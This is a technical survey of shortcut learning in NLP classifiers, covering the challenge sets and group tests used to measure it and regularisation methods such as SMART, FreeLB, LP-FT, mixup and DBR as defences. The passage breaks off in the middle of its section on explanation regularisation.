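# Regularisation and domain generalisation as defences against shortcut learning in NLP models

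## Shortcuts in text data and how robustness to them is tested

Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to rely on cues that predict the right answer in its training data but are not part of the task. For example, a model trained to identify paraphrases, or sentences that mean the same thing, might answer "same meaning" whenever two sentences share most of their words. It would correctly match "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights to Florida from NYC", but it would also wrongly match it with "flights from Florida to New York".

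The flight example comes from *PAWS* by Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), who found that real models behave much like this detector. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. BERT scored over 90% on QQP itself, but 33% on new pairs built from the same kind of questions, where the two questions in each pair use nearly the same words in a different order. Only about 31% of the new pairs are true paraphrases, so a program that always answered "same meaning" would have scored about the same.

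BERT was able to learn to use word order. When Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 of the new pairs to the training data, accuracy on such pairs rose to 85% and performance on QQP did not suffer. QQP alone had provided little training signal for word order, because only 20% of its roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words differ in meaning. Two families of training methods try to prevent this kind of failure without such hand-made data. Regularisers constrain how a model fits its examples, and domain generalisation algorithms use differences between sources of data.

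### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

Models like BERT reach a task in two steps. Pretraining on a large body of unlabelled text comes first. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as question pairs marked as duplicates or not. The usual objective in fine-tuning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples:

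$$f^{*} = \underset{f}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \frac{L(f(x_1),y_1)+L(f(x_2),y_2)+\dots+L(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the training texts, $y_1$ to $y_n$ their correct labels, and $L$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not separate cues that belong to the task from cues that merely accompany the label, a weakness that Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) stress in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Averaging also gives rare kinds of example little weight. In QQP, about 200 pairs, or 0.05% of the dataset, have identical words but different meanings, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

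The cues come mostly from how people collect and label the data, according to *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022). A crowd worker asked to write a sentence that follows from another will often just delete a few words from the original, so in the resulting dataset, shared words predict that one sentence follows from the other.

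Standard evaluation does not detect shortcut learning because it uses in-distribution (ID) test data. These come from the same source as the training data, so $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)=P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$ for texts $X$ and labels $Y$, and a cue that works in training also works in testing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learns position instead of shape, but a network using either rule would pass a test with the same layout. Moving the shapes exposes the error. Test data with the shapes moved are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ from the training data, $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$.

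Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a decision rule that passes in-distribution (ID) tests and fails out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. In work on text, the word more often means the cue that the rule uses, and "spurious correlation" is a common synonym. Both definitions depend on a human judgement about what the task is, since the training data are compatible with both the shortcut rule and the intended one.

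### Shortcuts in sentiment, inference and toxicity

A common example of a shortcut in sentiment analysis is the name "Spielberg". Many of the director's films got good reviews, so the name predicts a positive label although it expresses no opinion. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-count classifier to movie reviews and found that it gave "seagal", after the martial-arts actor, more weight than "failure". They distinguish such shortcuts from words that affect the sentiment by comparing near-identical contexts. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" begins a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" a negative one, so "refreshing" probably contributes to the sentiment. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" after "under the direction of" doesn't change the label.

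Product reviews also contain shortcuts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, found that the brand names Cuisinart and Pyrex were among the most influential words in a model's predictions on Amazon kitchen reviews. In one complaint about stale bread, replacing one occurrence of "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

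Natural language inference has a shortcut similar to the one in paraphrase identification. The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, the entailment disappears, but the premise still contains every word of the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment" both times. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 examples in MNLI, the standard training set, that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can account for them with a second shortcut, "negation means contradiction", and keep the overlap rule.

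In toxicity detection, the cues are words for groups of people. Comments that mention frequently attacked groups are often toxic, so models learn to associate words such as "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity, as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) note in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. This shortcut does harm even when average accuracy is high, because a moderation system that relies on it will flag harmless comments by or about members of these groups.

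A cue's presence in the data does not prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for use directly. They have a language model rewrite an example to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, then check whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue drops. Of ten candidate cues in MNLI, BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with a revised pretraining recipe, relied on six. On two sentiment datasets, the same procedure found no cue in use. This seems to conflict with the sentiment shortcuts that Wang and colleagues reported, such as "bread" and "Pyrex". The findings could both hold if sentiment shortcuts are numerous but individually rare, since *UNMASK* discards any pattern too rare for a statistical test, whereas Wang and colleagues went through the vocabulary word by word. If so, a defence would have fewer common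 shortcuts to target in sentiment than in inference.

### Three kinds of OOD test

Researchers who know a shortcut can build a challenge set, which is a test set of examples where the cue is unhelpful or misleading. HANS, which McCoy and colleagues made for inference, covers three shortcuts: word overlap and two narrower variants of it. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples per template. BERT and three older models were nearly perfect on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. On the others, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore score 50% on HANS overall by relying entirely on the shortcut, so the two kinds of example need separate scores.

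Other challenge sets neutralise the cue instead of reversing it. In FEVER, a dataset for fact verification, a model judges whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The annotators often made false claims by negating true ones, and in the training claims "did not" occurs with the label "refutes" 83% of the time. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a version of BERT on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% on a three-way task where always giving the most common label yields 33.3%. For their test set, FEVER-Symmetric, they took an original claim-evidence pair, wrote a second pair with the same label about a contrary fact, and also matched each claim with the other pair's evidence. Each claim therefore occurs once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so phrases in the claim don't predict the label,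 and a model that reads only claims scores 50%. An ordinary BERT model fell from 86.2% on FEVER to 58.3% on the new pairs.

The drawback of this control is that a challenge set tests only for shortcuts that are already known. It also seldom changes the shortcut alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, point out that template-made sets like HANS also shift background features such as syntax. A sentence like "The senator near the lawyer danced" is unusual in ways unrelated to the shortcut it tests.

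A second approach stays within one dataset and splits its test examples by whether the shortcut helps. Wang and Culotta put positive sentences containing "Spielberg" in the majority group and negative ones in the minority group, where relying on the name gives the wrong label. The main measure is accuracy on the minority group or, with several groups, worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any of them. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on the minority group. If 95% of the examples are majority examples and a model gets 98% of those right but only 40% of the rest, its average is still 95%. The vocabulary, writers and labelling procedure stay much the same across groups, so the test isolates the effect of the shortcut fairly well, but somebody has to mark which examples contain the cue.

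Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this setting subpopulation shift in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. Its toxicity dataset, CivilComments, has 448,000 online comments, labelled for whether they mention each of eight identities, including Muslim, Black and female. For each identity, *WILDS* measures accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments, and the lowest of the sixteen accuracies is the model's score. A model that treats "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity will do badly on non-toxic comments that mention Muslims.

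The third test, transfer, trains a model on one dataset or domain and tests it on another. Koh and colleagues reserve the term "domain generalisation" for this case, where the training and test domains do not overlap. Of the three tests, transfer is closest to actual use but hardest to interpret, because so much changes at once. Wang and colleagues observe that "delicious" is a genuine sign of a good restaurant review but no help with films. A model that relies on the word has not taken a shortcut, but it may still lose accuracy. Style also changes, and the survey by Li and colleagues contrasts the expert-written sentences in one film dataset with the long amateur reviews in another. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats such variation between domains and the reliance on spurious cues as separate problems.

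Labelling rules differ as well. Wang and Culotta label a comment toxic if its toxicity score, based on the share of raters who found it toxic, is at least 0.7, and non-toxic if the score is 0.5 or below. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) uses a single threshold of 0.5, so it labels a comment with a score of 0.6 as toxic, while Wang and Culotta's rule excludes that comment from the data.

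A shortcut can also keep working in transfer. Ravuru and Srivastava remark that a spurious pattern is usually present in a second dataset if both were built with the same annotation procedure. If crowd workers wrote the contradictions in both by adding "not", a model can use its negation shortcut to score well on the second dataset too. So a drop in transfer performance does not show that a shortcut caused it, and a good score does not rule out a shortcut.

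The drop is commonly measured by comparing accuracy on held-out data from the training source with accuracy on the new source, but Koh and colleagues warn that the new source may simply be harder. It is better to keep the test data fixed and compare a model trained on the old source with one whose training data included examples from the new source. There is rarely enough labelled data to do this fully, so *WILDS* often trains the second model on a mixture of both sources instead.

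### How adversarial robustness differs

Work on adversarial robustness also makes models fail on altered text, but it tailors the edits to a particular model. An attacker starts from an example the model gets right and searches for a small edit, such as a typo ("plcae" for "place") or a synonym, that changes the model's answer but not the correct one. The usual measure is how often the attack succeeds. Challenge sets, group tests and transfer tests use the same examples for every model, and an edit may change the correct answer. Although the full title of *PAWS* contains the word "adversaries", its word swaps usually change the correct answer, as when "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"

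The two kinds of robustness can conflict. A paraphrase detector that ignores word order gives the same answer however the words are shuffled. This makes it stable under harmless reorderings, but it is also the fault that *PAWS* tests for. Du and colleagues do connect the two, arguing that reliance on superficial cues also leaves a model open to attack. But resistance to typos and synonyms is weak evidence that a model has stopped counting shared words.

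### The recurring datasets

Most experiments on shortcuts in text use the same few datasets. In the table, "OOD partner" means the data researchers usually test a model on after training it on the listed dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Known shortcut | Usual OOD partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | Topic words and names, e.g. "sitcom" | IMDB and other review datasets |
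| Amazon reviews | Sentiment or star rating of product reviews | Brand and product words, e.g. "Pyrex" | New reviewers; other review datasets |
| QQP | Whether two Quora questions mean the same | High word overlap → "same" | PAWS |
| PAWS | Paraphrase, with high overlap in every pair | Built to defeat word overlap | Is itself the partner of QQP |
| MNLI | Inference across several genres | Overlap → "entailment"; negation → "contradiction" | HANS |
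| HANS | Inference on template sentences | Built to defeat word overlap | Is itself the partner of MNLI |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | Negation in the claim → "refutes" | FEVER-Symmetric |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Identity words → "toxic" | Its own identity groups |

SST-2, QQP and MNLI are three of the nine English language tasks in *GLUE* (2018). Their training sets are large, with 67,000, 364,000 and 393,000 examples respectively, according to *Pretraining Text Encoders with Adversarial Mixture of Training Signal Generators* (2022).

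"Amazon reviews" can mean any of several datasets, so results on "Amazon" from different papers are often not comparable. A two-class version has 3.6 million training reviews, though many experiments need only a small sample. The *WILDS* version keeps the five star ratings, tests on reviewers absent from training, and scores a model by its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues also tried shifts between product categories and over time, but left them out because accuracy hardly dropped. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third version, the BOSS benchmark, which pairs Amazon reviews with three other sentiment datasets and MNLI with three other inference datasets.

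The challenge sets are much smaller than the training sets. FEVER-Symmetric has 956 pairs in its original version. Zhang and colleagues put all but 677 of the 12,665 Quora pairs in PAWS into its training set. Accuracy on the 677 test pairs has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence for any method. Most of these pairs are not paraphrases, so a model can also gain accuracy just by answering "different" more often. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports accuracy on duplicates and non-duplicates separately.

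## Regularisers used when fine-tuning language models

A large model can fit the same training examples in many different ways. A regulariser narrows the choice through a penalty, perturbation or constraint added to training. In the simplest case it is an extra term beside the average loss:

$$\text{total loss}=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Fine-tuning with a regulariser minimises $\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average training loss, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its strength. The effect on a shortcut depends on what $\Omega$ measures. Suppose that one setting of the weights detects paraphrases by counting shared words, another compares what the sentences mean, and both fit the training data about equally well. The penalty favours the second setting only if $\Omega$ is larger for the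 first.

Most regularisers are designed to reduce overfitting, in which a model memorises accidental details of individual examples, rather than reliance on shortcuts, which hold across most of the training set.

### Loss shaping and other standard tools

Weight decay uses the penalty $\Omega(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, half the sum of the squared weights, so each weight shrinks towards zero unless a larger value lowers the loss. This penalises memorising examples one by one. A shortcut that explains most labels with one simple rule can incur only a small penalty, while fitting the exceptions increases it. Weight decay may therefore leave the shortcut in place and discourage the model from fitting the minority examples that contradict it.

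Dropout switches off random units during training. If $h$ is the output of a layer and $\xi$ is a vector of zeros and ones, each 1 with probability $p$, the layer passes on $\tfrac{1}{p}\,\xi\odot h$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $p=0.9$, one unit in ten drops out on average, and dividing by 0.9 keeps the expected output the same. No unit can depend on a particular other unit being present. Dropout therefore discourages solutions that depend on a few units, but the network can spread a cue such as word overlap over many units and still use it when some are missing.

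Early stopping ends training once accuracy on validation data stops improving. The validation data normally come from the same source as the training data, where the shortcut still works, so validation accuracy doesn't show whether the model relies on it. If the model learns the shortcut before harder features, stopping very early could leave it relying mostly on the shortcut.

Label smoothing changes the targets. Ordinary training gives the correct label a target of 1 and all others 0. With $K$ possible labels and a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$, the correct label gets $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and each of the others $\varepsilon/K$. The loss compares these targets $q_k$ with the predicted probabilities $p_k$:

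$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\log p_k$$

Paraphrase identification has two labels, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05. The next table shows the two losses for a correctly classified pair at three levels of confidence.

| Probability of the correct label | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.346 |

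The ordinary loss keeps falling as confidence in the correct label rises, whereas the smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95. Smoothing therefore prevents extreme confidence, but it doesn't necessarily change any answer. Of the QQP pairs with identical words, 80% are paraphrases. A model that uses only word overlap minimises its ordinary loss on these pairs by giving "same" a probability of 0.80. With smoothing, the best probability is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=0.77$, and the model still predicts "same" for every pair. Smoothing softens the targets equally for all examples, whereas confidence regularisation softens them most where a shortcut could supply the answer.

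Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already finds easy. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct label, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma=2$, an example at $p=0.9$ keeps 1% of its ordinary loss and one at $p=0.2$ keeps 64%. The harder example's loss is about 15 times the easier one's under ordinary training and nearly 1,000 times under focal loss. Of these standard tools, focal loss comes closest to addressing shortcuts, because minority examples are hard for a model that relies on the cue. But it also gives more weight to mislabelled and ambiguous examples, which are hard too. The weights also depend on the model's current confidence, so once a large model has memorised the minority examples, they lose their extra weight and the model can keep using the shortcut for everything else.

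### Perturbation and consistency

Another family of regularisers slightly disturbs the input or the network and trains the model to keep its prediction. The disturbance is usually added to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's first layer produces from the words. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) disturbs the embeddings instead of editing the text because a word's meaning depends on its context, so it is hard to be sure without human checks that replacing a word preserves the correct label.

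To compare two predictions, most of these methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/Q_k)$. It is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are equal and grows as they move apart. Its value depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$, so the methods add both directions to obtain a symmetric measure. With $x$ for the original embeddings, $\tilde{x}$ for the perturbed ones and $y$ for the correct label, a full version of the loss is

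$$\ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(\tilde{x}),y)+\lambda\left[D_{\text{KL}}(f(x)\|f(\tilde{x}))+D_{\text{KL}}(f(\tilde{x})\|f(x))\right]$$

Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, train with this loss, taking a single step to find the perturbation. One update on a question pair with the label "same", using $\lambda=0.5$, could go as follows:

1. The model gives "same" a probability of 0.9 on the original embeddings, for a loss of $-\log 0.9=0.105$.
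2. Backpropagation computes how this loss changes with each number in the embeddings. The program divides the resulting gradient by its largest absolute entry and adds 0.1 times the result to the embeddings. Each number moves by at most 0.1, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. On the shifted embeddings, the probability of "same" falls to 0.7, for a loss of 0.357.
4. The two KL terms are 0.116 and 0.154. Half their sum is 0.135, which brings the total to 0.597.
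5. The optimiser changes the model's weights to reduce this total, which raises both probabilities and brings them closer together.

The better-known methods keep different parts of this recipe.

| Method | Source of the perturbation | Task loss computed on | Symmetric KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Drop | A second random dropout pattern | Both passes | Yes |
| FreeLB | Several steps that raise the loss | Perturbed inputs | No |
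| SMART | A search for the largest change in prediction | Original input | Yes |
| R3F | Random noise | Original input | Yes |
| RoAST | One step that raises the loss | Both inputs | Yes |

Dropout trains a different random subnetwork at every step, but the finished model uses all its units. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu et al., 2021) addresses this mismatch without modifying the embeddings. It puts two copies of each example in the batch, so that each copy gets its own dropout pattern, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. If the subnetworks agree with one another, the full network should behave much as they do.

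FreeLB uses only the task loss. It starts with a random perturbation of the embeddings and adjusts it over several steps to raise the loss, keeping the result within a fixed distance of the original embeddings. Each step also yields a gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the weights once, which resembles training on a batch several times larger. Zhu and colleagues keep the same dropout pattern across the steps because otherwise each step would be computed for a different subnetwork.

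SMART, from Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most:

$$\Omega(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\tilde{x}_i-x_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(f(\tilde{x}_i)\|f(x_i))+D_{\text{KL}}(f(x_i)\|f(\tilde{x}_i))\right]$$

This term does not include the label $y$, so the penalty encourages stable predictions whether or not they are correct. SMART also limits how far the model can move in one update, a constraint discussed below with the other limits on drift.

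These searches take a lot of compute. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, count a backward pass as two forward passes, so a standard update takes the equivalent of three forward passes. FreeLB and SMART take at least six. The paper's method, R3F, replaces the search with random noise and takes four. An optional variant, R4F, also rescales the classifier's weight matrices so that the classifier cannot magnify small changes in its input.

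The amount of computation a method needs can decide whether a team uses it. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for separating the logical form of an argument from its content. It reports using FreeLB on a smaller model to stabilise aggressive debiasing. The team switched to a KL term for the larger model because FreeLB needed too many passes.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, work out what such penalties have in common. For a small perturbation $\epsilon$, the prediction changes by roughly $J\epsilon$, where the Jacobian $J$ lists how strongly each output probability responds to each input number. They show that the KL penalty is approximately a weighted measure of this response:

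$$D(f(x+\epsilon),f(x))\approx c\sum_k\frac{(J\epsilon)_k^2}{f_k(x)}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the divergence. Dividing by $f_k(x)$ penalises the same change in probability nine times as heavily for a label with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the formula depends only on how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the input.

A KL penalty on sensitivity to small embedding noise does little to discourage a model from relying on word overlap. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" still share all their words after the noise is added. A model that counts shared words will therefore give nearly the same answer with and without the noise, and its penalty will be close to zero. A model that tracks word order may well be more sensitive. The perturbations also do not change the label, so they never turn a high-overlap pair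 labelled "same" into one labelled "different".

The penalty is more likely to work on a shortcut based on one word. If a sentiment prediction depends heavily on "Pyrex", the gradient at that word is large, and a perturbation that follows the gradient will mostly change that word's embedding. Penalising the resulting change in the prediction could make the model less dependent on the word. But Jiang and colleagues let each embedding number move by at most 0.00001, far less than the difference between most pairs of words. A prediction that is stable under such small changes may still change when "loaf" replaces "bread".

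### Staying near the pretrained weights

The reason to limit drift is that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can damage what the model learned about language in pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this damage representational collapse. To measure it, they fine-tune a model on one task, freeze it, and train a new linear classifier on top for another task. If the classifier does poorly, the fine-tuning has removed information that the second task needed.

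A direct remedy is to penalise distance from the starting point. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed this for image models under the name L2-SP:

$$\Omega(\theta)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta_S-\theta_S^{0}\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta_{N}\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the squared distance between the pretrained weights $\theta_S$ and their original values $\theta_S^0$. The second applies weight decay to the new classifier weights $\theta_N$, which have no pretrained values. If a pretrained weight moves from 0.8 to 0.7, its squared distance is 0.01. Weight decay would instead penalise its squared value, 0.49, and keep pulling it towards zero and away from its pretrained value. Early stopping also keeps the weights near their starting values, but only by cutting training short. Another version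 of L2-SP multiplies each weight's squared distance by an estimate of its importance to the original task, so that the important weights move least.

*Recall and Learn* (2020) applies the idea to language models in an optimiser called RecAdam. At step $t$, RecAdam gives the new task a weight of $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$ and the pull towards the pretrained weights a strength proportional to $1-s(t)$. The pull is therefore strongest at the start and fades around a midpoint $t_0$, at a speed set by $k$. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) gives a simpler form, which sums the squared distances from the pretrained weights and leaves out the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output.

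SMART limits drift by penalising, at every update, the difference between the model's current predictions and those of a running average of its recent versions. The weights can move a long way as long as the predictions change slowly, and this average moves with the model. L2-SP instead penalises the distance between the model's weights and the fixed pretrained weights.

#### Updating only some of the weights

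Instead of penalising movement, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, block part of it. Their method, Child-Tuning, uses the whole network to make predictions but multiplies the gradient $g$ by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(g\odot M)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and a weight with a zero in the mask is not updated. One version draws a new random mask at each step and scales up the remaining gradients to compensate for the masked ones. The other chooses the mask once, before fine-tuning. For each weight, it computes the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, which estimates the weight's Fisher information. Only the weights with the highest values, between 10% and 30% of the total in the experiments, are then trained.

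Xu and colleagues justify the random version by arguing that it favours flat solutions over sharp ones. A solution is sharp if small changes to its weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they do not. Random masking adds noise to the updates, and noisy updates tend to leave sharp solutions and settle in flat ones, which tend to do better on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation seeks flat solutions more directly, by computing the loss after a small change to the weights chosen to raise it. Flatness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, not which cues the model uses, so a solution that relies on a simple rule that works on nearly all the training data can also be flat.

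RoAST combines selective updating with the perturbation loss described above. Kim and colleagues argue that adversarial training alone produces large updates, which can destroy useful pretrained knowledge. During each epoch, or pass through the data, their program adds up the squared gradients of each weight. It then ranks the weights by this total and converts the rank into a probability $p$ of being updated, so that important weights usually change and unimportant ones seldom do. A random draw with probability $p$ sets the mask $m$ to 1 or 0, and the update is

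$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{p}\,g$$

A weight with $p=0.25$ changes in about one step out of four, but by four times as much, so its expected change is the same. Kim and colleagues treat this rescaling as optional because RoAST sometimes worked better without it.

Both importance scores are computed from the training examples. If a shortcut predicts most of the labels, the weights that encode it may have large gradients and be among those still free to change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that a model trained with RoAST can still pick up annotation artefacts from its dataset, and they suggest adding a separate debiasing objective.

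#### Training the classifier first

Fine-tuning normally begins with a pretrained encoder, which turns text into features, and a classifier, or head, with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that training both at once can damage good features. While the head is still poor, the encoder compensates by changing its features, but only for the training inputs.

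Fine-tuning all of a model's weights together can distort a feature that pretraining got right. Suppose a model computes one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a head weight $v$. The correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has already set $b_1=b_2=1$. In all the training examples, $x_2=0$. If $v$ starts at 0.5 and all three weights train together in small steps, $v$ rises to about 0.83 and $b_1$ to about 1.20. Their product is 1, so the training error is zero. But $b_2$ receives no gradient and stays at 1, so the model multiplies $x_2$ by 0.83 instead of 1. Training the head alone would have set $v=1$, after which neither $b_1$ nor $b_2$ would need to change.

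The remedy, LP-FT, first trains the head on frozen features (linear probing, LP) and then fine-tunes all the weights (full fine-tuning, FT). Kumar and colleagues prove the distortion result for two-layer linear networks, assuming that the pretrained features are good and that the test data contain directions absent from the training data. Stopping early does not remove the problem, because the distortion begins while the head is still learning. In their experiments, which use images, LP-FT changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

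In their comparison of the two methods, one correct rule holds for both the training and the test data, and the risk comes from inputs that the training data don't cover. Shortcuts cause a different failure because they are present in the training data, but their relation to the label changes afterwards. If the frozen features already encode how many words two sentences share, the head can learn to use that cue in the first stage, before the encoder is updated. Keeping the weights near their pretrained values helps only if the intended solution is closer to those values than the shortcut solution is.

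### Mixup

Mixup trains on blends of examples. It draws two training examples with inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ and labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, picks a random proportion $\mu$ between 0 and 1, usually from a beta distribution, and forms

$$\tilde{x}=\mu x_i+(1-\mu)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\mu y_i+(1-\mu)y_j$$

Words can't be averaged, so mixup for text blends the embeddings or later-layer representations of two training examples, along with their labels. If a positive review contributes 70% and a negative one 30%, the target is a 0.7 probability of "positive". The model learns to change its prediction gradually between training examples, which discourages abrupt decision boundaries and extreme confidence.

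Blending can preserve a shortcut exactly. Let $c=1$ if a review mentions Spielberg and 0 if it does not, and suppose this cue matches the label in both examples being blended, so $c_i=y_i$ and $c_j=y_j$. The blended cue is then $\mu c_i+(1-\mu)c_j$, which equals the blended label $\tilde{y}$. A model that predicts sentiment from the name therefore fits the blended examples as well as it fitted the originals. Mixup would weaken the association if it paired examples with the same label but different values of the cue. However, choosing such pairs requires knowing the cue, and ordinary mixup pairs examples at random.

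### Suspect words and explanations

The remaining methods act on particular words. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), who introduced MASKER, treat heavy reliance on a few keywords as a kind of shortcut. In their example, a classifier for the topic "Apple" that depends on the word alone will accept "I ate an apple this morning" and may miss a sentence about Tim Cook that never names the company.

MASKER first finds its keywords, either by comparing word frequencies across classes or by fine-tuning an ordinary model and collecting the words that receive the most attention, the internal weighting of one word by another. Frequency alone tended to select uninformative words such as "305", while attention found words such as "watch". Two extra losses then apply. Keyword reconstruction hides some of the keywords and trains the model to recover them from the surrounding text. Entropy regularisation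 does the reverse: it removes some of the other words and pushes the prediction for what remains, $\hat{x}$, towards the uniform distribution $U$:

$$\Omega_{\text{entropy}}=D_{\text{KL}}(U\|f(\hat{x}))$$

With two labels, the penalty is 0.51 for a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 and zero for an even split, which trains the model not to be confident from keywords alone. This is desirable for a review with the keyword "Spielberg", but MASKER treats the keyword "superb" the same way, even though it does express an opinion, because the method assumes that any small set of dominant words is suspect.

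Divergence-based regularisation, which Li, Tang and colleagues introduced in *DBR* (2025), masks influential words and trains the model to give the same prediction without them. An ordinary fine-tuned model first identifies the words through integrated gradients. This technique moves from an all-zero embedding to the real one in small steps, averages the gradient of the correct label's probability along the way, and multiplies it by the distance covered. The words with the highest scores in each example become its suspected shortcuts. Training then minimises

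$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\text{JSD}\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{masked}})\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of the two predictions with their average $m$: $\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\|m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|m)$. Unlike the noise in R3F or SMART, the mask removes a whole word. If a prediction of "contradiction" depends on the word "not", masking "not" will change the prediction and increase the penalty.

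But the most influential words may also be the ones that should determine the label. In the paper's example, "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", masking could remove "excellent". To reduce this risk, DBR varies the probability of masking between examples. It trains a second model on the suspected words alone and measures how unevenly that model spreads its probability over the labels. DBR treats a confident prediction as a sign of a shortcut. Within each batch, it masks the suspected words with probability 1 in the example with the most uneven prediction and keeps all of them in the example with the most even prediction.

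This protects examples whose top words do little to predict the label by themselves. It does not obviously protect examples with a word like "excellent", from which a model can predict a positive label with great confidence. The method relies on the assumption that a model that can predict the label from a few words is probably using a shortcut. That is often reasonable in inference, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, but much less so in sentiment analysis, where one adjective may determine the label. The experiments in *DBR* cover inference, fact verification and paraphrase identification, but not sentiment analysis.

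Explanation regularisation gets around this ambiguity by asking people which words matter, so it needs more than labelled text. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, write its general form as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Phi(\hat{r},r)$$

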